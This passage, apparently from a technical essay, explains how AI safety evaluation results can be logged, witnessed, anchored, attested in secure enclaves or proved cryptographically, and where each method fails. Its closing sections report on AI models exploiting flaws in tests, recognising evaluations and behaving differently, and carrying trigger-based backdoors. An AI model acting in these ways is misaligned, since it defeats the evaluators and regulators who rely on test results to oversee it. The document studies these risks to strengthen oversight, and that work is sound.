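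Witnesses don't read the entries, which keeps the work light enough for organisations to do it for free. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out that the witness of a firmware log could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. A project called the Witness Network maintains open lists of logs for witnesses to sign. Valsorda used the network for a small public directory of encryption keys, described in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*. The directory's software accepts a log state if two of three chosen witnesses have signed it, and collecting the signatures adds less than a second.

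Requiring signatures from two of three witnesses is a weak rule, though. A dishonest witness could sign one version of the log with one honest witness and a conflicting version with the other, so both versions would have two signatures. In this demonstration the log's operator, Valsorda's company Geomys, also runs one of the three witnesses, so it could do this without colluding with anyone. People who monitor a log can reduce the danger by requiring more signatures than ordinary readers do. In Valsorda's example, if readers require three signatures out of ten, monitors should require at least eight. Three plus eight is more than ten, so at least one witness must have signed both the version readers saw and the version monitors saw, and if that witness is honest, both groups saw the same log.

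Witnessing works in 2026 but is still young. Google's log team lists development and staging witnesses on Transparency.dev and is still preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page lists a testing witness, a staging witness that the company has load-tested with 50,000 logs, and a production witness under construction. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its service has decent odds of encountering bugs. Custodians in different places hold 15 purpose-built devices, but the devices all depend on the reputation of the same team at Google. IPng's two working witnesses publish keys for both the post-quantum signature ML-DSA and Ed25519, an elliptic-curve method that the December findings may affect.

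The operator of an evaluation log could start using these services now, but a regulator would probably want to wait for the production versions and pick witnesses that don't all answer to the same company or government.

### Anchoring

An operator can also put the log's root into a second record that it doesn't control, usually a public blockchain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this on a 10,000-event log of AI agents' actions. They created a second history that branched off the log at ten different points. Without the second record, their checks caught none of the ten branches, since each was valid in itself. When they put the root on a blockchain after every 100 events, the checks caught all ten.

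Bindschaedler and colleagues also measured how much computation an anchor takes and projected the fees. Recording 100,000 events, with one anchor per 100 events, would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring an evaluation log's root once a day would cost roughly $2,500 a year on Ethereum and less than a dollar on the cheaper network. OpenTimestamps anchors records on Bitcoin for free, but it takes some hours.

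A dishonest operator could anchor both histories. Readers therefore need to know beforehand which blockchain account belongs to the operator and which anchor counts. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the earliest anchor for each batch as valid and any later, conflicting anchor as evidence of cheating. The operator can also delay an anchor while it decides what to keep, so somebody has to watch for gaps. Anyone can use anchoring today without asking a witness, but it exposes a false history only if a reader looks up the anchor.

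### Certificate Transparency

The biggest working example of these logs records website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to the bank's domain name. Hundreds of certificate authorities can sign such statements. In 2011 intruders broke into one, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which makes certificates public so that domain owners can look for ones they never requested.

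A certificate authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several logs. Each log operator returns a signed promise to add it, typically within 24 hours, and the authority puts these promises into the final certificate. The makers of the major browsers have the power to require promises from at least two logs, and their browsers reject certificates without them. Monitors download new entries and alert the owners of the domains. Chrome's engineers also run a monitor that checks the logs themselves for missing certificates and inconsistent trees, according to a presentation on Transparency.dev. The logs have exposed authorities that issued certificates they should not have, including Symantec.

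The browser, however, gets only a promise that the certificate will be logged, not proof that it has been. A dishonest log operator can sign the promise and never add the certificate, or add it only to a history that monitors don't see. Treitz modelled the arrangement in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist within the model. If the logs and the monitor are honest, people can always work out which authority issued a false certificate, but a dishonest log operator can hide the entry from an honest monitor, and then nobody is blamed. None of the browsers in Treitz's comparison requests an inclusion proof from the log, partly because the request would reveal which sites the user visits. Each browser accepts promises from only seven or eight log operators, and an attacker can choose which two to use, so any two dishonest operators are enough.

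Chrome partly closes this gap by sending a random sample of certificates to a Google server, which checks that they are in the logs. Treitz found that this exposes both dishonest authorities and dishonest log operators, as long as Google's server is honest. It only helps with the small share of certificates that are sampled. To protect privacy, a browser in the opt-out version of the programme can send no more than three reports in its lifetime (Thompson, 2024, *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*).

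Sampling is more likely to catch an attack on many people than an attack on a few. If browsers check each certificate with probability *p* and an attacker shows false ones to *n* browsers, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If browsers check one certificate in 10,000, an attack on 10,000 browsers has a 63% chance of discovery, and an attack on five has a 0.05% chance. An operator who wanted to hide an evaluation report might need to deceive only one regulator, so sampling would be of little use against it.

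Treitz's results for gossip show that comparing signed roots can reveal that a log operator equivocated, but not whether the certificate authority did anything wrong, because the roots don't contain the certificate. Likewise, a regulator with two conflicting roots from an evaluation log could prove that the operator had cheated but would not know what the hidden report had found. The evaluator therefore has to keep the signed report and be able to hand it over.

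*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026), a draft standard, builds public logging into the issuing of certificates, so a certificate cannot exist outside the log's tree. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) gives a practical reason for this: quantum-resistant signatures are large, so logging certificates separately would add too much data. The certificate authority DigiCert (2026) expects the public infrastructure in the first quarter of 2027 and a dedicated list of authorities in Chrome in the third. Chrome and Cloudflare planned their live experiment without outside witnesses, according to slides on Transparency.dev. In May 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) announced that Chrome would start taking applications in July from parties wishing to co-sign such trees, but only for testing.

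### SCITT and the evaluator's report

Certificate logs accept only certificates. RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, is a 2026 internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues that extends the idea to any signed statement about a product. They wrote the architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), with software in mind but left the content of the statements open, so it would suit an evaluation report.

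In SCITT's terms, the evaluator is the issuer and the log operator is a transparency service. They would register the report like this:

1. The evaluator signs a statement. SCITT allows an issuer to sign a hash when the content is too large or too secret to send, so the statement can carry the commitment and leave out the report. Two fields remain readable: the issuer, which is the evaluator, and the subject, which could be the hash of the model snapshot.
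2. The evaluator identifies itself to the service and submits the statement. The service checks the signature against the list of keys or certificates that it trusts.
3. The service applies its registration policy, the rules for what it admits. It might require a number in the evaluator's series, or accept only evaluators on an official register.
4. The service adds the statement to the log, say as entry 512.
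5. The service returns a receipt, a signed inclusion proof for entry 512. The evaluator attaches it to the statement, and the regulator can check both offline with the public keys of the service and the evaluator.

If the evaluator later finds a mistake, it registers a second statement with the same issuer and subject, and readers can find both. The operator may change the registration policy at any time, but it must log each version and apply the latest one. It must also give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. An operator that followed the standard would therefore leave a record of the new rule if it stopped admitting a certain kind of evaluator.

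The service must not release a receipt before it has registered the statement. A computer can report that it has saved a file when the file is still in temporary memory, and a crash at that moment leaves the evaluator with a receipt for an entry that no longer exists. Waiting until each entry is on disk prevents this but slows the log. Beshane measured about 27,000 receipts a second without the wait and about 240 with it. Even the slower log could handle some 20 million reports a day, so an evaluation log has no reason to skip the wait.

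SCITT's rules on equivocation are less definite. Birkholz and colleagues require everyone with access to the log to see the same sequence, but they let each service ensure this through secure hardware, agreement among several operators or cryptographic evidence. Receipts must support inclusion proofs and may support consistency proofs. A regulator choosing a SCITT service should therefore ask who its witnesses are. Under the standard, registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it.

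### Agreement among admitted operators

With a ledger, several operators have to agree on an entry before it counts. Suppose *n* operators run it and up to *f* of them may be faulty, meaning they crash, stay silent or lie. How many votes, *v*, should an entry need?

The ledger has to keep working when *f* operators are silent, so *v* can be at most *n* − *f*. The rule also has to prevent two conflicting entries from both getting enough votes. Any two groups of *v* voters have at least 2*v* − *n* members in common. That overlap must include an honest operator, who will not vote for both entries, so 2*v* − *n* has to be at least *f* + 1. Putting the two conditions together gives

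*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

A ledger with seven operators can therefore tolerate two faulty ones, and an entry needs five votes. For evaluation reports, the seven might be two labs, two evaluators, two universities and a regulator. Any two groups of five share at least three members, and since no more than two can be dishonest, at least one shared member is honest. If two operators want different versions of entry 512, that honest member will refuse to vote for the second version, so only one can get five votes.

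Three dishonest operators would be too many. They could delay messages to split the four honest operators into two pairs, then vote with each pair for a different entry, so that both entries received five votes. They could also stop voting, which would halt the ledger because only four voters would remain. Five colluding operators could sign a new version of the whole history. Readers who had saved an old root would notice, so consistency proofs are useful for a ledger as well.

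Somebody has to approve the seven operators, which makes this a permissioned ledger. Otherwise, one person could join under many names and outvote everyone else.

### Rewriting a proof-of-work chain

Anyone can join Bitcoin without approval. To stop a participant from gaining extra influence by joining under many names, Bitcoin makes influence depend on computing power. Miners have to do a large amount of calculation, called proof of work, to add each block, and participants follow the chain with the most work behind it. To remove a report's hash from an old block, an attacker has to redo the work for that block and every later one, and overtake the honest miners while they continue to add more.

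Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, calculated the attacker's chances in the 2008 paper that introduced it. Suppose the attacker has a share *q* of the computing power and honest miners have the rest, *p*. If *q* is less than *p*, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability (*q*/*p*)ᶻ. An attacker with 10% of the power who is six blocks behind has a chance of (1/9)⁶, or about two in a million.

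The real risk is greater because the attacker has been mining in secret while the honest miners found those six blocks. The attacker will have found λ = *zq*/*p* blocks in that time on average, here about 0.67, and sometimes several. Nakamoto adds up the possibilities, with *k* as the number the attacker has actually found:

*P* = 1 − Σ (λᵏ e^(−λ) / *k*!) × (1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z* − *k*)), for *k* from 0 to *z*

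An attacker with 10% of the computing power (*q* = 0.1) has a 0.00024 chance of success, or about one in 4,100, once six blocks follow the one holding the transaction (*z* = 6). With 30% of the power the attacker succeeds 13% of the time, and with half or more the attacker always succeeds. Nakamoto counts only the blocks after the one holding the transaction. Fassbender's rule of six confirmations counts that block too, so only five follow it, and the attacker with 10% of the power has a chance of about 0.0009.

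Smaller chains are more exposed, because an attacker needs less equipment to control a large share of the mining power. In September 2025 miners replaced the latest 18 blocks of the cryptocurrency Monero, cancelling more than a hundred transactions. Observers attributed this to Qubic, a rival project that had attracted a large part of Monero's mining power. The rewrite went well beyond Monero's normal safety margin, which makes recipients wait ten blocks before they can spend what they receive.

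A rewrite like that would do limited damage to a timestamp. If a report's hash was in one of the discarded blocks, miners could include it again in a later block. The new timestamp would be perhaps an hour later, and the evaluator would have to build a new proof. Backdating a report by a year would be much harder, because the attacker would have to redo a year of the whole network's mining work. An evaluator who uses a large chain and waits a few hours before relying on the timestamp is safe enough.

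### Log or ledger

| Method | Cost | Wait | What the reader relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log with one operator | one server | milliseconds | the operator shows everyone the same log |
| Witnessed log | one server, and witnesses that may work for free | about a second | enough of the witnesses are honest |
| Anchored log | one server, plus anything from nothing to about $7 per anchor | until the next anchor, then up to several hours | somebody compares the log with the anchors |
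| Ledger with seven admitted operators | seven servers, and a procedure for choosing who runs them | usually seconds | no more than two operators are dishonest |
| Proof-of-work chain | a fee per transaction, which many entries can share | about an hour for six blocks | no attacker has close to half the computing power |

*Do you need a Blockchain?* (2017), by the computer scientists Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais, sets out a well-known test for choosing among these. They ask whether there is a record to keep, whether several parties write to it, and whether those parties could use a trusted third party that is always online. If such a third party exists, they advise against a blockchain. Otherwise, the record needs a permissionless chain if some of its writers are unknown. If all the writers are known but don't trust each other, a permissioned chain will do, and it should be public if outsiders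 have to check the record.

Evaluation reports clearly pass the early questions, since labs, evaluators and regulators all write or read them and none fully trusts the others. The choice therefore depends on whether they have a third party they can all trust. An ordinary log operator would not qualify, because it could show the regulator a different history from the one it shows everyone else. With good witnesses it can't do that undetected, and the parties need to trust it only to accept entries and keep the service running. A witnessed log would then be enough, and seven organisations would not need to maintain a ledger together. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who favour anchoring, concede that a log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have agreed on an auditor, and that a public chain makes sense when the parties have no neutral intermediary in common.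 They base this on reasoning about trust, not on a test of the alternatives. An American lab and an American evaluator could probably agree on a log, but American and Chinese labs seem less likely to.

An operator who can't change past entries can still refuse to add new ones. If the operator depends on the lab for money and ignores the evaluator's submission, the log contains no record of the refusal. The evaluator says it sent the report, the operator says nothing arrived, and witnesses can't settle the dispute because they see only the states the operator sends them. Submitting a commitment instead of the report hides the number 14, but the operator can still see who the evaluator is. On Bitcoin, if one miner ignores a transaction, the next can include it. To keep it out for good, miners with a majority of the computing power would have to reject other miners' blocks that contain it.

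This is a good argument for a permissionless chain but a poor one for a permissioned ledger. In the ledger with seven operators, an entry needs five votes, so three operators can keep it out by voting against every block that contains it. If the same seven organisations each ran a separate witnessed log, the evaluator would need only one of them to accept the report. SCITT lets an issuer register one statement with several services and attach all the receipts. Readers would have to search seven lists, which is a nuisance, but software can handle it. A legal order that reached all seven operators would defeat either arrangement.

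Several witnessed logs therefore look like the better choice for evaluation reports, with a Bitcoin timestamp as a fallback if every operator refuses an evaluator's report. The timestamp would prove the report's date, but a regulator scanning the logs for reports about the model would not find a 32-byte hash in a Bitcoin transaction, so the evaluator would still have to publish the report or send it to the regulator directly.

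### Who reads the log

A public log exposes a false entry only if somebody checks it. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. Anyone who held the matching private key and could intercept the traffic might have been able to impersonate the service to devices that trusted Fina. Fina had put the certificates in the public logs, but nobody publicly pointed them out until a post on Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Two days later, Zhang (2025) noted in *Incident Report*, a message to a security mailing list, that three were still valid.

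Cloudflare was about as well placed as anyone to notice the unauthorised certificates, because it runs certificate logs and operates a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits to three failures. Its monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. It had no adequate filter for the huge number of legitimate certificates it handles, so its staff could not keep up with manual reviews. And because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its own domains.

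The harm seems to have been small. Fina described the certificates as internal tests, Cloudflare found no sign that anybody had misused them, and Chrome, Firefox, and Apple and Android devices didn't trust Fina by default. Cloudflare considers itself lucky to have found them. Most of the software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left them out without that software rejecting them for it.

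An evaluation log would be harder to monitor than a certificate log in one respect. A domain owner can recognise a false certificate because it knows which certificates it asked for. An evaluator can do the same for reports registered under its own name, but nobody can tell from a commitment that the 14 inside should have been 40. Valsorda considers entry design the most important part of setting up a log, and says an entry needs enough information for monitors to find those that concern them, but not so much that it reveals private data. For an evaluation report, that suggests making public the evaluator, the model's hash, the report's number in the series and any earlier entry it corrects. A program could then detect that number 5 is missing, or that a lab's new model has no entries a week before launch.

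Somebody would still have to act on what the program found. Cloudflare received two private reports about the 1.1.1.1 certificates, on 2 and 3 September, and its staff misclassified both. They began investigating only after a message appeared on a public mailing list.

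## Connecting the record to the test that was run

Even a log with honest witnesses and attentive monitors can contain a number that nobody measured. Suppose entry 512 is the evaluator's signed report that the lab's snapshot completed 14 of 200 hacking tasks. Allen and colleagues argue that an entry of this general kind, recording that model X received input Y and returned output Z, doesn't prove that X produced Z. Proving this also wouldn't make X trustworthy, because knowing which model gave an answer doesn't establish that the model behaves well.

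### How a valid entry can be wrong

A record can be misleading even when its hashes match, its signatures are valid and its timestamp is correct. An outside evaluator often tests a model over the internet while it runs on the lab's computers, so the lab could connect the evaluator to a more cautious model than the one it released. The evaluator could invent some of the transcripts, or use the wrong settings by mistake. A bug in the scoring script could turn 40 successes into 14.

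A regulator can catch the scoring bug without new technology. The manifest contains hashes of the transcripts and the script, so a regulator who obtains those files can confirm that they are the originals and redo the count. But the files don't show which model wrote the transcripts. Allen and colleagues rightly note that proving this takes either secure hardware or computationally intensive cryptography.

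The entry still has some value because it commits the evaluator to a claim that others can refute. If a second evaluator tests the same snapshot and counts 40, the first can't deny having reported 14. But this only helps if somebody repeats the test, which seldom happens.

### How attestation works

Secure hardware can run the test and sign the result. It does this in an enclave, the kind of sealed environment that Tang wants developers to use for their system-card tests. Even the owner of the computer can't read an enclave's memory. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe similar procedures. For the lab and the evaluator, it would go roughly like this:

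1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads. These hashes are the enclave's measurements.
3. The enclave creates a fresh key pair. The chip signs the measurements, the new public key and a random number chosen by whoever is checking, which stops anyone from passing off an old signature as a new one.
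4. The lab and the evaluator check the signature and compare the measurements with those of the program they agreed to run. If the program's source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, they can work out the expected measurements themselves.
5. The lab encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can open them. The evaluator does the same with its tasks and scoring script.
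6. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything it has received, runs the test and counts the successes.
7. The chip signs the result together with the hashes and the measurements.

With H standing for SHA-256 again, the evaluator ends up with

*A* = Sign(measurements, H(weights), H(tasks), H(script), "14 of 200")

This attestation goes into the log with the report. If the lab had loaded a weaker model, H(weights) would not match the hash of the released model. The evaluator can't invent transcripts, because the count comes from the enclave, and nobody can change the figure of 14 without invalidating the signature.

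The guarantee is only as good as the program in the enclave. Trask and colleagues give the example of a program that lets an administrator log in and change the code after the chip has signed the measurements. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a comparable flaw in WhatsApp's enclave system for AI features. The system loaded some configuration files after the chip had measured the software, so a malicious insider could have made it run other code unnoticed. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them serious.

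Researchers also keep finding new weaknesses in the hardware. If a chip's secrets leak, whoever has them can sign false attestations with any date, so an evaluator should timestamp an attestation straight away, as it would any other signature.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 4 to fit in the enclave's memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. On the knowledge test, the model scored 51.4% in the enclave, and 52.6% and 48.6% on two ordinary machines. Schnabl and colleagues attributed such small differences to random variation in the model's answers.

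The enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models. By the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's introduction puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times the GPU's, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU. If each of the 200 hacking transcripts ran to 10,000 tokens, the test would take twelve and a half days in the enclave instead of under three hours on the GPU.

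A subtler difficulty arises when the audited model is a compressed version of the deployed one. Before the audit, an enclave can compress the full model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could then deploy the full model and treat the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. Their results give some reason for doubt. The full model scored 58.9% on the knowledge test, which differed from the compressed model's score by seven points, though the full model also had a larger context size. A gap of that size could matter a lot if the test measured a dangerous ability and the result was close to a threshold.

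In this design, the company also runs the released model in an enclave, which won't start unless the weights match the audited hash. Each user can get a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. A regulator investigating an incident could then tell whether the model involved was the one that completed 14 tasks.

Everyone has to trust Amazon, which provides both the secure hardware and the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so readers can choose which attestation to believe. But a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights or the test.

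### The double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind announced a more ambitious trial on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam whose questions the student can't see beforehand. Developers sometimes train on test questions by accident, and contracts may not prevent it. Trask and colleagues cite an earlier study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models examined.

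Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the code that runs it and the cloud computer, with one Nvidia H100 GPU. Two evaluators tested the model separately. AVERI, a non-profit AI verification institute, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, which runs code in the enclave only after both sides have approved it.

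According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, evaluators in a 2026 pilot couldn't see the weights of Google's model, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. The pilot was the first to protect both a company's proprietary model and an evaluator's private test. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

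The chip attested to the software that the enclave had loaded, but the evaluators could not inspect all of it. Trask and colleagues had designed a way to check the lab's code without revealing trade secrets. The lab would black out the sensitive parts, and a checking program would confirm that those parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. The pilot did not use this method because it would have meant rebuilding Gemini's software from open-source components, which was too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system exactly, because private signing keys go into each build. In addition, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

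In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, which makes the result weaker than the word "cryptographic" suggests. Enclaves are normally convincing because the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat the customer. The arrangement was probably good enough to stop prompts from accidentally entering Google's training data, but it would be much weaker evidence for a regulator who suspected Google of swapping the model.

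The public learned very little about Gemini, because the technical report gives no scores, no hash of the weights and no attestation that a reader could check. An attestation could have tied the responses to the model, but probably not the grades to the responses, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses themselves. Trask and colleagues present the pilot as a demonstration of the method, and it succeeded as one. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

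Enclaves can hold much larger models than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a light model from 2025. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, spread over eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform. Ordinary use of the model was 5–7% slower in the enclave. With tools that record the model's internal activity, the slowdown was about a third, because these tools make the main processor send instructions to the GPU one at a time over an encrypted connection. The overhead that Schnabl and colleagues measured in 2025 is therefore no longer much of an objection. Models that need many machines at once are harder to run in enclaves, and Trask and colleagues list them as future work.

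A hacking test would be harder to seal off than either set of prompts, because the model needs computers to attack. Unless those computers are also inside the enclave, the attestation doesn't show that they were as vulnerable as the evaluator intended.

### Which model was it?

Trask and colleagues identify the model only as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and more than one model may have had that name. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* lists a preview version from June 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) came out in July and says that such cards may change as a model is "improved or revised". A reader of the pilot's report in 2028 will not be able to tell which weights the evaluators tested.

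The company can also change what runs behind a product name. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling customers: send some requests to a smaller model, compress the weights, skip layers, shorten the context, cut the reasoning budget or reuse an old answer to a similar question. Any of these could change the result of a safety test.

A hash of the weights would fix one part of this, and publishing it reveals nothing useful about weights that run to billions of numbers. But the same weights can behave quite differently with another hidden prompt or without the filters that block dangerous answers. Song therefore proposes a commitment that also covers number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token. An evaluator's manifest should cover these too. A less serious problem is that saving identical weights in a different file format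 gives a new hash, so the lab and the evaluator have to agree on the format first.

A regulator with the right weights and settings could run the test again, but the same model often gives slightly different results on the same input. Computers round decimal numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and sometimes on which other requests are running. The error is tiny, but if two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs, and every later token may then be different. In a hacking task, that could turn a failed attack into a successful one.

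Models also choose tokens partly at random, but the evaluator can make those choices repeatable by recording the seed, the number that determines them. Rounding is harder to deal with. Allen and colleagues describe software that forces every machine to add in the same order, and a looser approach that accepts small differences within limits measured beforehand. For an exact replay, the evaluator needs to use the fixed-order software in the original test, because adding it later can't make that test repeatable.

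Exact replay would also allow disagreements to be settled with little computation. Suppose the lab and the regulator both rerun a task and get different results. Each hashes its computer's memory after every step, and they compare their hashes from the halfway point. If the hashes match, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving, and after 20 comparisons they find the one faulty step among a million. A referee then only has to repeat that step. But both sides need the weights, which the lab in the running example refuses to hand over.

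### Proofs without the weights

A zero-knowledge proof would let the regulator check the model's output without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. The lab publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model, and commits to all the intermediate values. It then proves that these values satisfy the equations that define the model.

The regulator can check the proof with far less work than running the model, thanks to shortcuts like the following one. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the lab claims that *C* = *AB*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Working out *AB* in the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications. Instead, the regulator picks a random column of numbers, *r*, after the lab has committed to *C*, and checks whether

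*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes 3*n*² multiplications, about 1,400 times fewer if *n* is 4,096. If the calculation uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Real systems use more elaborate versions in which the regulator never handles the matrices, and they add random masking to keep the weights secret.

South and colleagues proposed such proofs for evaluations in 2024. Schnabl and colleagues preferred enclaves and considered the proofs orders of magnitude slower. Some current systems are still slow even with tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports taking between 104 and 526 seconds on ordinary processors to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2, depending on the model's size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B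 and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for 6.4 cents. A sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. If each of the evaluator's 200 transcripts were that long, proving them all would take about 22 hours and cost about $55, which any evaluator could afford. Checking a 4,096-token proof takes only 19 seconds on one processor core, though the proof file is 135 megabytes.

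Sable has two limitations that matter for safety reports. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so for now it is meant for open-weight models. It also uses whole numbers instead of the usual decimal arithmetic to avoid the rounding problem, and the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original only 86.3% of the time. A proof that this version completed 14 tasks doesn't establish that the original would, so the proof applies to the model the public uses only if the company serves the whole-number version.

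Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time and by default proves only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the time a fast commercial set-up needs just to read the input.

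Several projects save time by proving only random samples of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached a 70-billion-parameter Llama model this way, though in a single run. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the checker samples *k* pieces at random, the chance of catching at least one wrong piece is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

Song sets the threshold σ at one half and samples 105 pieces in each of three categories. The samples are this large because they are chosen by hashing the provider's own commitment, so a dishonest provider can keep making new commitments until it gets an easy sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. Below the threshold there is no guarantee, so a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch companies that swap in a cheaper model. It would be a poor choice for a safety test, where changing a few tokens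 can turn dangerous instructions into a refusal.

*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a faster check that follows a random path through the model's recorded activity. The lab needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record, and the verifier needs about 12 milliseconds to check it. The check can catch a lab that runs the wrong model but records the run honestly, because different models leave different traces. Allen and colleagues caution that protecting against a lab that fabricates the whole trace is still an open problem.

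For the lab and the evaluator, an enclave is currently the better choice, because the lab has to run the model itself to make a zero-knowledge proof and would see the evaluator's private tasks. Proofs suit published tests better, especially on open-weight models, because anyone can check a proof years later without relying on secrets stored in a chip.

### What perfect attestation would leave open

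Even if the enclave has no flaws and every reader accepts that this exact snapshot completed 14 of these 200 tasks, the regulator still has to decide what that score means. It may be a poor measure of the model's ability to break into real systems, because the tasks may be too easy, out of date or unlike real networks. A model can also pass a task by exploiting a mistake in the test, such as by finding the answer in a file that the evaluator forgot to delete, and the enclave would count that as a success and sign it. The US standards agency NIST calls such exploits evaluation cheating and warns that models may find new ways to cheat as they get better at solving problems.

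The result also depends on how hard the evaluator tried. Suppose it allowed one attempt per task and the model had a 7% chance on each, which gives the 14 successes. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.93²⁰, or 77%, and the model would complete about 153 tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the increase would probably be smaller, but a patient attacker can try more than once. The manifest lists the number of attempts and the tools, so readers can see whether the evaluator obviously made little effort. However, no proof can rule out that a better prompt or better tools would have raised the score.

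A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (June 2026) reported that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. One Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Keeping the prompts secret stops a lab from training on them, but it doesn't stop a model from recognising that a prompt looks like a test. Somebody could also have trained the model to behave well until it meets a particular trigger, and Allen and colleagues point out that no generally effective method can find such a backdoor, even with full access to the weights.

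Enclaves could help here indirectly. A model's internal activity may show that it has recognised a test even when it writes nothing about it, but labs rarely let outsiders examine that activity because they fear losing the weights. Pour Demain's proposed system would let evaluators record and even alter the activity while the weights stay in the enclave. The trial on GLM-5.1 measured how fast such tools run but did not test whether they can expose a model that is hiding an ability.

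## Results that are never recorded

Hashes, witnesses and attestation protect results that somebody has chosen to record. Completeness, meaning that the record contains every result it should, is much harder to achieve, because a missing result has no hash, signature or receipt to check.

### Twelve entries from twenty tests

Suppose the lab tests its snapshot for twenty dangerous abilities before launch. The model stays below the lab's danger threshold in twelve tests and exceeds it in eight. The lab logs the twelve passing results and deletes the other eight. When a regulator checks the log, all twelve inclusion proofs lead to the signed root, the consistency proofs show that nobody has replaced an entry, enough witnesses have signed, and every timestamp is earlier than the launch. If the lab ran the tests in an enclave, the twelve attestations are valid too. The log would look the same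 if the lab had run only those twelve tests.

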